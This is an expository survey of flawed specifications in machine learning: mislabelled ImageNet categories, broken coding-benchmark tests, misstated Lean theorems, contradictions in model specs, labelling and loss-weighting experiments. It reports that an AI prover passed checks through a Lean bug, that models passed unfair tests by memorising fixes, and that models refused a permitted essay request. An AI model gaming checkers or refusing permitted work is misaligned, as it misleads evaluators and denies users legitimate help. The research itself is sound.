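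*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) traces many of the faults to the way ImageNet's creators collected the labels. The creators took category names from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and typed them into search engines. Each image therefore had a proposed label before anyone looked at it. Paid workers then saw a grid of images for one category and selected those that contained the object, with instructions to ignore anything else in the picture. Nobody asked the workers to choose between categories or told them what the other categories were, so they would accept a picture of a bathtub for both "tub" and "bathtub".

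Some of ImageNet's 1,000 categories overlap, although none were supposed to. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) sorts 151 of the categories into 48 problematic groups. "Maillot" appears twice, once for dancers' tights and once for a one-piece swimsuit. WordNet defines "sunglass" as a lens that focuses the sun's rays to start a fire, but the pictures collected for it show sunglasses, which already had their own category. Other groups contain an object and one of its parts, such as a keyboard and its space bar, or things that usually appear together, such as a microphone and a stage.

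Image categories can be flawed even for animals, which biologists have already classified. Luccioni and Rolnick (2022), in *Bugs in the Data*, had 20 experts check ImageNet's 269 wild-animal categories and all 13,450 of their validation images. The experts found 11.5% of the categories unclear and 11.9% overlapping. For example, "tusker", an elephant with long tusks, overlaps with "African elephant", and "meerkat" overlaps with "mongoose" because a meerkat is a kind of mongoose. They also found that 12.3% of the images were mislabeled, with rates ranging from 7% for birds to 27% for reptiles.

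In the category "black-footed ferret", an endangered species that few people see, 48 of the 50 images were wrong, and almost all 48 showed domestic ferrets. A second labeller with the same instructions and no training in zoology would probably have made the same mistakes.

*Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) tested whether classifiers had learned such habits. The researchers first relabelled the validation set, allowing each image to have several correct labels. Six classifiers proposed extra labels for each image, and the researchers kept the original label where all six agreed with it. Five people then checked every proposed label for the remaining 24,889 images. About 29% of the relabelled images showed either several objects or an object with more than one category name.

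Beyer and colleagues then calculated the score of an imaginary "unbiased oracle", which knows all the correct labels for an image and picks one at random. If image $i$ has $k_i$ correct labels, the oracle matches ImageNet's label with probability $1/k_i$. Its expected accuracy on a category with $n$ images is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{k_i}$$

The best classifiers of 2020 beat the oracle across the 253 ambiguous categories in the comparison. If ImageNet's label were picked at random from the correct ones, a classifier could do this only by luck, however well it recognised objects. VGG16, an older classifier, beat the oracle in only some of the categories.

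| Category | Unbiased oracle | VGG16 | Noisy Student, a top model in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop computer | 29.9% | 60.0% | 71.1% |
| Convertible | 73.0% | 78.6% | 97.6% |
| Cucumber | 74.2% | 70.5% | 93.2% |
| Muzzle | 73.8% | 55.0% | 100.0% |
| Swing | 87.5% | 72.0% | 100.0% |

A photograph of a desktop computer usually also shows a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, all of which are ImageNet categories. The Noisy Student model still predicted whichever one ImageNet used as the label 71% of the time. Beyer and colleagues conclude that such models learned the biases of the labelling procedure.

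When an image contains several objects, models predict ImageNet's label more often than a random choice among the objects would. They could do this without learning anything odd if they picked the main object and ImageNet's label usually named it, but Tsipras and colleagues have evidence that this isn't the full explanation. In their sample of 10,000 images, 2,156 contained several objects, and for 650 of those most people chose a main object other than the one in ImageNet's label. Models still predicted ImageNet's label on these 650 images much more often than a random choice would.

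In some pictures labelled "pickelhaube", a spiked helmet, people see mainly a military uniform. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that models learn that uniforms often appear in pictures labelled "pickelhaube" but helmets rarely appear in pictures labelled "military uniform". The duplicate labels "sunglass" and "sunglasses" name the same object, so models can't choose between them by recognising different objects.

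These habits also distorted the measurement of progress. Beyer and colleagues compared classifiers' accuracy on the original labels with their accuracy on the new ones. Among the less accurate half of the classifiers, one extra point on the original labels corresponded to 0.86 extra points on the new ones, compared with only 0.51 among the more accurate half.

### Finding wrong labels automatically

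Checking images by hand is slow. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) introduces a method that finds suspicious labels by comparing them with a classifier's predictions. The method first splits the data into, say, four parts, trains a classifier on three of them and records the classifier's probabilities for the fourth. Repeating this for each part gives every example a set of probabilities from a classifier that did not train on it.

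Each category $j$ then gets its own threshold,

$$t_j=\frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x\in X_j}\hat p(j\mid x)$$

where $X_j$ is the set of examples labelled $j$, and $\hat p(j\mid x)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to $j$ for example $x$. In words, the threshold is the classifier's average confidence in a category on the examples with that label. Without separate thresholds, a category that the classifier tends to be overconfident about would attract too many examples.

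Next, the method selects the categories whose probability reaches their threshold and takes the most probable of these as the example's likely true category. In a case adapted from Northcutt and colleagues, the thresholds are 0.6 for "fox" and 0.8 for "dog", and a picture labelled "fox" gets a probability of 0.1 for "fox" and 0.9 for "dog". Only "dog" reaches its threshold, so the method counts the picture as a dog mislabelled as a fox.

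These counts fill a table with a row for each given label and a column for each likely true category. Every example off the diagonal is a suspected error. The researcher removes these examples and trains a new classifier, giving extra weight to categories that lost many examples.

The method is good at finding stray errors. Northcutt and colleagues changed 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a smaller image collection, so that they knew which ones were wrong. They report figures for two versions of this test. The method found 84% of the changed labels in one and 91% in the other, and 77% to 78% of the labels it flagged were wrong. It works because a classifier trained on mostly correct labels will predict a different label for the occasional mislabeled image.

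Bad categories are harder for confident learning to handle, because it assumes that every example has exactly one true label and that the chance of a mistake depends only on that label. A picture of a bathtub has no single true label if "tub" and "bathtub" are both on the list. The method still picks one, and it moved 539 ImageNet training images from "tub" to "bathtub" and 417 between two categories that are both named "maillot". Northcutt and colleagues note that such large counts help reveal duplicate categories. But the method also moved 437 images from "green lizard" to "chameleon" and 435 the other way, and those are different animals. A person has to work out whether the categories are wrong or just the labels.

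The method may not flag mistakes that are consistent. Most of ImageNet's validation pictures labelled "black-footed ferret" show domestic ferrets, which have no category of their own. If the same is true of the training pictures, the classifier will learn to call domestic ferrets black-footed ferrets with high confidence, and its predictions will match the wrong labels.

People checked a sample of 500 ImageNet labels that the method had flagged and found problems with 58%, including plain errors, pictures with several objects and bad categories. Removing flagged images does not fix a bad category. It improved accuracy on one of the two categories named "maillot", but both stayed in the list.

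Several groups have since relabelled the validation set, but their corrections often differ. Kisel and colleagues compared these efforts and found that only 33% of the validation images had the same label in every study that reviewed them. On those images, nearly 94% of the original labels were correct. Each study interpreted the categories in its own way, so relabelling did not help much where the definition was unclear.

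Renaming a category can greatly raise a model's measured accuracy. All of the ImageNet validation images labelled "canoe" show kayaks, which have no category of their own. Kisel and colleagues tested OpenCLIP, a model that classifies a picture by matching it with the text of category names. It recognised 48% of these images under the original name and 100% when the researchers changed the name to "kayak", so the wrong name had caused many of its apparent errors.

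Other repairs include merging duplicate categories and accepting any label that fits an object in the picture, as Beyer and colleagues' accuracy measure does. These changes make new scores hard to compare with old ones, which is one reason the original labels have stayed in use so long.

### Coding tests

Programmers can solve the same problem in many ways, so developers usually grade a model's program by running tests on it. SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses problems that people had already fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and has to edit the code to solve the problem. Its solution must pass the tests written for the original fix, as well as older tests that check whether everything else still works. The model doesn't see any of the tests.

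The tests for each SWE-bench problem were written to check one particular fix, so they may reject a different fix that works just as well. In 2024, OpenAI tried to deal with this by having three engineers review each of 1,699 problems. The 500 kept after the review became SWE-bench Verified, which developers soon adopted as a standard measure of coding ability.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports many faults that earlier screening had missed. The audit covered the 138 problems that the company's model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%).

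In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests were too narrow and required details that a correct solution didn't need. One problem was to make a diagramming tool read Python's type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data it expects. The tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, but that name wasn't in the description, so a working solution that used any other name failed with an import error.

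In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. In one case, the original fix addressed three faults in a mathematical function and the tests covered all three, but the description included only one. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

OpenAI reviewed only problems that were difficult for o3, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty problems it found are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. The true share could be higher, because a test that accepts wrong programs makes a problem easier, and the audit was less likely to include easier problems.

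Models could sometimes pass an unfair test by remembering the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that the web framework Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the problems. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions in detail. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. It stopped reporting the scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

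OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a later audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. The best score on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken, and OpenAI reviewed those in two ways. In one review, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five experienced engineers looked at each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its earlier recommendation.

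The audit sorted the faults into four types:

- **Overly strict tests** require a particular implementation that the instructions don't specify.
- **Underspecified prompts** leave out requirements that the hidden tests check and that a programmer couldn't reasonably infer.
- **Low-coverage tests** check too little, so an incomplete solution can pass.
- **Misleading prompts** point towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

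Low-coverage tests produce false positives, while the other three types mostly produce false negatives. The two reviews disagreed most about low coverage. The engineers chose it as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review.

The scores suggest that models passed unfair tests here too. The best model scored 80.3%, or about 587 of the 731 tasks. If 200 tasks were broken, only 531 were sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the same review's count, about 30 of the broken tasks had low-coverage tests, so the model passed at least 26 whose tests were too strict or whose instructions were incomplete or misleading. It may have guessed the missing requirements from the surrounding code or remembered the original fixes. In its February study, OpenAI had found some memorised material from SWE-Bench Pro, although much less than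 from SWE-bench Verified.

Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so those tasks may still contain faults. Such faults can distort scores, and they can also affect training, because developers use tests as rewards. Researchers have planted faults in such rewards to see what models learn from them.

### Formal statements of theorems

A computer-checked proof can also prove the wrong statement. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, a small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. The kernel doesn't check whether the statement someone typed matches the problem mathematicians had in mind.

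In November 2025, Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, produced a Lean proof of problem 124 from a website that collects the mathematician Paul Erdős's questions. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works on Lean, asked for someone to confirm that the formal statement was right before people got excited. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, replied that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked the question, but that there were two versions of it (Zulip Chat Archive, *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, 2025). The system had proved the easier one, which Erdős included in two problem collections in 1997. The harder version came from an earlier paper by Erdős and three colleagues, and the proof did not appear to address it.

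Bloom speculated that Erdős might have meant the harder question and written it down wrongly. If so, the specification error was already in the source, and an accurate translation into Lean would have preserved it.

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom discuss an earlier project in which an AI system attempted 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and settled nine. The nine came from seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously solved. In one of the other three, the system had proved a variant and the main problem remained open. In another, the answer depended on what Erdős meant by "density". For their own benchmark of 68 conjectures, Adamczewski and Bloom usually chose the hardest version when a problem was unclear, and Bloom reviewed every statement that software had translated into Lean.

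*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) looked for misstated theorems on a larger scale, in five popular collections of Lean problems. Including later versions and copies, these contain about 10,000 problems. Some of the paper's automatic checkers flag numbers that make a theorem false or assumptions that contradict each other, and others flag places where Lean's arithmetic differs from ordinary mathematics. The checkers produced 4,833 warnings, and a computer proof confirmed a fault for 398 of them. The same problem can appear in several versions and many of the warnings are false alarms, so these figures are not error rates.

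Lean's arithmetic makes it easy to state the wrong theorem. For natural numbers, which have no negatives, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0. Suppose someone wants to state that $(n-3)+3=n$ for every integer $n$. If they use natural numbers instead, the statement is false at $n=2$, where the left side is $0+3=3$. Lean also defines 2/0 as 0, so a formula can have a value in Lean even where it is undefined in ordinary mathematics.

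Contradictory assumptions make a theorem too easy to prove, since anything follows from a contradiction. An early version of one problem about repeating words contained a condition that no word could satisfy, so a prover could derive the conclusion without solving the problem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that faults in these collections can raise AI provers' scores by making theorems easier, or lower them by making theorems impossible to prove.

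The original problem can also be wrong. One problem starts with the equation $x^2+y^2-1=4xy$ and sets $u=y-2x$, which gives $u^2-3x^2=1$. The solutions should satisfy $u+x\sqrt3=(2+\sqrt3)^n$, but the problem swaps $x$ and $u$. The Lean version copied this mistake and also left out the definition of $u$.

Auditors can make mistakes too. Ammanamanchi and colleagues say that the Lean version of a linear algebra exercise omits an essential assumption, that the vector space has finite dimension. But the result is true in any dimension given the axiom of choice, which Lean's mathematical library uses, so the Lean statement is correct and more general than the exercise.

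Faulty checking software can also accept invalid proofs. In older versions of Lean, a bug allowed a command called `apply?` to report success without a proof that the kernel had checked. At least three solutions from the AI prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug. Ammanamanchi and colleagues take this as a warning that provers trained by reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole that raises their reward, though three solutions don't establish that training had taught the model to look for the bug.

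Careful experts also make mistakes in formal statements. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months writing Lean versions of the main theorems from 50 papers in that leading journal. They reviewed every statement by hand, then had two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, look for remaining errors. The models found mistakes in 11 of the 50 statements, and the team fixed them before publication.

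In another seven papers, the models found that the published theorem omitted an assumption, usually a trivial one. One theorem gave an upper bound with a factor of $\log \ell$ for a quantity that is always positive. When $\ell=1$, that factor makes the bound zero, so the theorem is false. The authors had meant $\ell$ to be at least 2. A human reader would probably supply this assumption without noticing, but in Lean someone has to write it down.

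Browning and colleagues told the models to look for unexpectedly simple proofs or disproofs, since either could mean that a theorem was misstated. They also report that by October 2026, Formal Conjectures, a public collection of open problems in Lean, had 3,604 statements, and its contributors had made 511 corrections to statements that didn't match the original mathematics. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) tests whether AI models can tell if a Lean statement faithfully expresses a claim in ordinary language.

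### Written rules for language models

Companies that train language models also write documents describing how the models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. These documents guide training, but there is no proof-checking kernel to check them and no list of correct answers, so it is hard to know where to look for faults.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* (October 2025), used disagreement between models to look for contradictory or vague rules, which each model may interpret differently. Models trained on clear rules for a situation should behave similarly in it.

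The researchers drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. For each pair, they had a language model write a request that made it hard to respect both values. One request asked for a paragraph promising a company's board, with no caveats, that moving to cloud computing would halve its costs. They also wrote versions in which the user clearly favoured one of the two values. This produced more than 410,000 scenarios, from which they selected a varied set of 300,000.

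Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI then answered the requests. Another model scored each answer on both values, from 0 (strongly opposed the value) to 6 (strongly favoured it). Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement by calculating the standard deviation of the twelve scores for each value and taking the larger of the two. They treated 1.5 or more as high disagreement, which guarantees that at least two models were 3 or more points apart. In over 70,000 scenarios, most of the models differed substantially.

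To see whether disagreement pointed to faults in the rules, the researchers checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's model spec. Three models, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, judged whether each answer complied, and the majority verdict counted. o3 was also one of the five models under test. The most interesting cases were those where all five answers failed, because if five models try different approaches and none complies, there may be no answer that satisfies the rules.

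| 1,000 scenarios drawn from | All five answers comply | All five answers fail |
|---|---|---|
| All scenarios | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among the twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

All five models failed almost five times as often in scenarios where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly as in random scenarios. In a finer breakdown, the rate rose from 0.7% where disagreement was lowest to 9.7% where it was highest. An answer counted as a failure if the judges found that it broke a rule or found it ambiguous.

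Zhang and colleagues then read some of these cases to see what was wrong. In one, the spec required models to assume that users had good intentions but also to avoid giving information that could cause harm. A user asked for something with both legitimate and dangerous uses, so models broke a rule whether they answered or refused. In another, models had to discuss whether a company should charge different prices in richer and poorer regions. One answer stressed fairness and another stressed the market, and the judges found that both broke the rule to take an objective point of view. The spec had not explained what an objective view on such a question would be.

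The rules can also be too loose. When a user in danger asked how to make weapons for self-defence, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to build a gun. Some also suggested legal ways to stay safe, while others only refused. The judges accepted all the answers because the spec gave them no basis for rating the more helpful ones higher.

The judges often disagreed. Each pair reached the same verdict on 68% to 77% of answers, and overall agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When one user asked for a science course for home-schooled children that left out evolution and climate change, the judge o3 accepted an answer that provided one because nothing in it was false. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected the same answer because leaving out well-established theories made it less accurate. Zhang and colleagues argue that such disagreements are useful because they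 show which wording needs to be clearer.

The results depend heavily on the judging. If one objection is enough to fail an answer, all five models fail in 49.4% of the scenarios with the highest disagreement, instead of 9.7%. The rise in failures as disagreement increases is therefore better evidence than any single failure rate. But this rise could also occur because some requests are harder, which would make models both disagree more and break clear rules more often. The contradictions the researchers found by reading the cases are stronger evidence that the spec was at fault, but they are selected examples rather than a count.

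Searching for disagreement between models also misses problems when all the models make the same choice. For example, all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues think these refusals broke the spec's rules that no topic is off limits and that models should be able to present any point of view. It is debatable whether the models or the rules were at fault.

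Where the rules left room for choice, models from different companies tended to choose differently. Claude models gave more weight to ethical responsibility, Gemini to emotional depth, and the models from OpenAI and xAI to efficiency. The study can't show whether these preferences came from the companies' written rules, from other parts of training, or from both. It checked compliance only with OpenAI's spec, because that was the only detailed one available to the public at the time.

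## Experiments that change a classifier's labels or loss

A controlled experiment can measure how much harm a faulty specification does. An audit can show that the specification is faulty, but it usually can't measure the harm, because nobody has trained the same model on a corrected version. In a controlled experiment, researchers keep the images or texts and the learning algorithm fixed, change only the labels or the loss, and compare the resulting models. One experiment changed the question that labellers answered. Another kept the labels and changed how much each kind of mistake added to the loss.

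### Labelling facts and labelling violations

If a school bans meals with a lot of fried food, a developer might automate the check by asking people which photographs show a lot of fried food, training a model on the answers, and treating every "yes" as a breach. Logically, this should give the same result as asking people which meals break the policy. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested this with four invented rules.

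| Setting | An object breaks the rule if it has any of these features | Average difference between the two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | High skin exposure; text or graphics; short shorts or a short skirt | About 10 points |
| Meals | High sugar; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | About 20 points |
| Dogs in flats | Large; badly groomed; appears aggressive | About 20 points |
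| Online comments | Negative about race, religion or similar traits; threatening; obscene | About 10 points |

Each setting had 2,000 photographs or comments. One group of people marked which of the three features were present, without being told about any rule, and the researchers counted a violation if a person marked at least one. Another group read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their answer. Twenty people from each group labelled each item. The researchers recruited 3,373 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and nobody did both labelling tasks for the same setting.

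The table shows the difference between the two groups in the share of people whose answers amounted to a violation. That share was usually higher among people who only recorded features, by 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs and by less than 8 for clothing and comments. The two groups differed significantly on 3.5% of the comments and 37.8% of the meals, and on 63% of the meals whose features people disagreed about.

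People who read the rule also knew more about the situation, so Balagopalan and colleagues gave a third group the context without the rule. For example, they told this group that the question was whether clothes "could be worn in an office or school setting". This group's answers still differed from those of the people who judged violations, and the context made no significant difference for meals and dogs. It also didn't matter whether people judged the violation before or after the features, or whether they were asked about violating the rule or complying with it.

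The researchers then trained models on each set of labels, using ResNet-50 for images and ALBERT, a small language model, for comments. They tested the models on new objects and counted as correct the answers given by people who had judged violations. In all four settings, the models trained on factual labels were less accurate. They also wrongly reported more violations, because their training labels contained more violations.

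Training on factual labels instead of violation labels reduced accuracy as much as making 20% to 40% of the training labels noisy or discarding 50% to 95% of the data. For comments, replacing ALBERT with a larger model, BERT, improved accuracy by 2.1% when both learned from factual labels. Keeping ALBERT and switching to violation labels improved it by 5.5%, but results for comments varied a lot between training runs, and this comparison was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

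### Why this is an error of definition

Careless mistakes would mostly average out over twenty people, but here both groups could follow their instructions perfectly and still disagree. The problem is that the developer defined a violation as a feature that somebody would report without knowing about the rule. More labels of the same kind would not help, because reporting a feature is only a proxy for judging whether the rule was broken.

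Careless ticking may have contributed, because a single stray tick was enough to create a violation. If people wrongly tick each of three features 5% of the time, independently, about 14% of objects that don't break the rule will be labelled as violations. But carelessness is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because for 11 of the 12 features, people also marked the individual feature more often when they did not know the rule.

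Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people who judge violations give the object the benefit of the doubt. Wrongly finding a violation may harm someone, whereas misdescribing a skirt is only a mistake. A labeller who thinks a false accusation is three times as bad as a missed violation should report a violation only when more than 75% sure. If that labeller is 60% sure that a skirt is short, they would call it short when asked for a description but would not say that it breaks the dress code. Nobody has confirmed this explanation, and Balagopalan told Zewe (*Study*, MIT News) that the team had not explicitly tested why the difference arises.

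Whether the factual labels are wrong also depends on what the school wants. A school that wanted strict enforcement might prefer the harsher model. Balagopalan and colleagues treat direct judgements as correct because the aim is to automate human judgement, but they leave open whether people ought to settle the facts first.

The gaps may differ in size in other settings. The researchers picked objects in which at least one forbidden feature was arguably present, so ordinary photographs would probably include fewer borderline cases. They also planned a similar study with experts such as doctors and lawyers, who might judge differently from online workers. They recommend collecting labels by asking the question the system will have to answer. A developer who can't afford a full new set can at least test the model on such labels, and might fine-tune it on a small number of them.

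### Later work and language models as judges

There seems to be no direct replication. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) comes fairly close. It randomly assigned people to five versions of a task labelling hate speech and offensive language, then trained a BERT model on the labels from each version. The share of texts labelled hateful or offensive differed considerably between versions, and so did the models' predictions. But the experiment varied only the task's design and did not compare factual labels with labels of rule violations.

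Developers now often ask a language model to judge violations instead of training a classifier on human labels. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) found that how the model is asked also affects its judgments. They gave six judge models 500 conversations and 57 rules simplified from OpenAI's Model Spec. Each judge saw the rules one at a time in some tests and all together in others.

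In one conversation, an AI told a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a 10-year-old and advised trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it saw only the rule against giving regulated advice, but none when it saw the full list of rules. Depending on the judge, violation rates differed significantly between the two conditions for 65% to 79% of the rules, and almost all of those rules had lower rates with the full list.

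Some of the disagreement comes from small errors adding up across rules. If a judge has an independent 1% chance of wrongly reporting a violation of each rule, checking 57 rules separately will wrongly flag about 44% of conversations that break none of them. This could help explain why inconsistency rose from roughly 10–30% of conversations with two rules to 40–80% with all 57, but it can't explain why judges also became more lenient on individual rules.

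Making the judges give a verdict on every rule before the overall verdict reduced inconsistency in three models and increased it in two. Training a judge to be consistent helped, and so did rewriting the rules, so Liao and colleagues think the inconsistency comes from both the judges' reasoning and the rules. Their experiment is only loosely comparable to the human one, because the model judges were told to apply a rule in both conditions.

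Other evidence on whether language models share people's leniency is indirect. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which GPT followed legal precedent more consistently than human judges did and was not influenced by how sympathetic the defendant seemed. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) found that language models overestimate how much people punish breaches of social norms. By contrast, *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) found that models consider a rule's purpose as well as its text, much as people do, although changes to the prompt and the answer scale also shifted their judgements.

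Models also differ in how they separate description from judgement. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) gave six models 697 pairs of equally qualified people from different demographic groups, and asked who was likely to get the better outcome and who should get it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 treated the two people equally much more often on the second question than on the first, while GPT-5.5 did so slightly less often. None of these experiments asked a language model whether a feature was present and, separately, whether the same object broke a rule, so it is unknown whether factual questions make language models harsher, as they did with people.

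### Building unequal costs into training

In medicine, people often state that some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose missing a case of pneumonia does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, and count the harm of a false alarm as 1. If a patient has pneumonia with probability $p$, treating them does $1-p$ harm on average and not treating them does $9p$. Treatment does less harm when $9p>1-p$, which means when $p$ is above 10%. In general, the threshold is the harm of a false alarm divided by the sum of the harms of a false alarm and a missed case, here $1/(1+9)$.

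A developer can build these costs into training by multiplying the loss on pneumonia cases by nine. Alternatively, the developer can train with a neutral loss, which gives every case the same weight, and adjust the predictions afterwards. If the neutral model gives pneumonia a probability $q$ and its weight is $w$, the adjusted prediction is

$$\frac{wq}{wq+(1-q)}$$

With $w=9$, a probability of 10% becomes 50%, so a 50% cutoff on the adjusted prediction is the same as a 10% cutoff on the original. Given unlimited data and a flexible enough model, both methods lead to the same decisions.

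Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, compared the two methods on real tasks, giving one category a weight of 99 and every other category a weight of 1. One task was diagnosis from 91,324 chest X-rays, each with one automatically generated label, using a 121-layer image model. The researchers gave the heavy weight to four conditions in turn. The other task was classifying small images of everyday objects from the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 collections, using a model with 86 million parameters. Here they gave the heavy weight to the hardest category in each collection, which was cats in CIFAR-10 and maple trees in CIFAR-100.

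They trained each model five times and scored both methods on the weighted loss, which weighted training minimises. They also scored the final decisions, giving more credit for correct answers in the heavily weighted category.

| Category with weight 99 | Weighted loss: weighted training | Weighted loss: neutral training, then adjustment | Reduction in loss | Decision score: weighted → adjusted |
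|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% | 0.292 → 0.309 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% | 0.355 → 0.363 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% | 0.333 → 0.333 |
| Infiltration (abnormal material in the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% | 0.597 → 0.597 |
| Cat | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% | 0.988 → 0.989 |
| Maple tree | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% | 0.960 → 0.969 |

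Neutral training followed by adjustment had the lower average loss every time. For every condition except infiltration, even its worst run beat the best run of weighted training. The final decisions improved less, and for two conditions not at all, because a better probability changes a decision only if it moves across the decision threshold. Without the adjustment, the neutral model did worse than the weighted one on pneumonia.

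Unlike in the dress code experiment, the weighted loss correctly matched what the user wanted, so the result is a failure to learn rather than a specification error. It shows that training on a loss that accurately reflects what people want can still work poorly.

### Why weighting might hurt learning

Autor and colleagues explain the result by the fact that a loss determines both what a model should predict given what it has learned and how much the model gains by learning more. A heavy weight gets the predictions right but can reduce the gain from learning more.

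Suppose half the patients in an invented group have pneumonia, and a model learns to split the group into a low-risk half, with a 20% chance of pneumonia, and a high-risk half, with an 80% chance. Under the neutral loss, learning this split lowers the average loss by 28%. Under 99-to-1 weights it lowers the loss by only 15%, because the best weighted predictions for the two halves are 96% and 99.7%, which are nearly the same. Training adjusts the model according to the slope of the loss, so a distinction that barely changes the loss produces only a weak training signal.

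The explanation fits rare diseases less well. Pneumonia appeared in only 0.3% of the training images. In the two-category formula, splitting patients with a 0.3% risk into two equal groups, with risks of 0.1% and 0.5%, lowers the weighted loss by 8% but the neutral loss by only 4%. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that weighting can increase the gain from learning at extreme probabilities, and that it might work better where early learning is easy.

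Noise may also be part of the explanation. The training set contained only about 200 images labelled pneumonia, and with a weight of 99, any chance quirk in those images had a large influence. Autor and colleagues doubt a related explanation, that equal weights give more precise estimates, because the neutral model should then do better even without adjustment. But however much it has learned, an unadjusted model can do worse just because its outputs don't reflect which errors matter more, so that comparison doesn't rule out noise.

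### When adjustment afterwards works

In *Contrasting Cost-Agnostic and Cost-Sensitive Losses under Limited Model Capacity via H-Consistency*, Finocchiaro, Shah and Tambe (2025) found the opposite with very simple models. On a set of German credit records, where one mistake cost five times as much as the other, the average cost was 0.796 with neutral training, 0.685 after the researchers adjusted the threshold, and 0.627 with weighted training. Their models could only separate the two categories with a straight boundary. Moving the threshold shifts this boundary but can't change its slope, and the best slope may depend on the costs.

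The gap narrowed with a larger network. The two studies are therefore compatible, because a small model may have to use its limited capacity on the boundary that matters, while a large one can learn good probabilities everywhere. Even with large models, the advantage of neutral training may be small when there are only two categories. Autor and colleagues report that their earlier work on distinguishing pneumonia from everything else found an economically small effect. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026), which gave each example its own cost, found that no method of building costs into training consistently beat standard training on real data.

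Adjusting the threshold after training lets hospitals that weigh errors differently share one model, but it needs accurate probabilities. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) warns that fixed thresholds can fail when a model is overconfident or otherwise badly calibrated, meaning that its probabilities don't match how often the predicted events happen.

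*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) points out that good calibration isn't always enough either, because it concerns averages. Suppose a model predicts an 8% risk for every patient in a group where half have a 1% risk and half have a 15% risk. The model is perfectly calibrated for the group, but a 10% treatment threshold leaves every high-risk patient untreated. No adjustment based on the 8% alone can separate the two halves.

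Autor and colleagues tested only classifiers with fixed categories, so their result may not hold for language models used as judges. Such judges often give a verdict without a probability. Liao and colleagues' judges, for example, answered "yes", "no" or "unsure", which leaves a developer almost nothing to adjust. A developer who wanted to count some errors as worse than others would first have to get probabilities from the judge and check them against cases with known answers.

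## Experiments that put known faults into a reward

Researchers can corrupt the reward in reinforcement learning, where there are often no labels to corrupt. They start with a verifier they trust, such as a program that compares an answer with the correct one, and add a fault of their choosing. They train a language model on the faulty rewards and then grade it with the original verifier. They measure the harm from the fault by how far this model scores below one trained on clean rewards.

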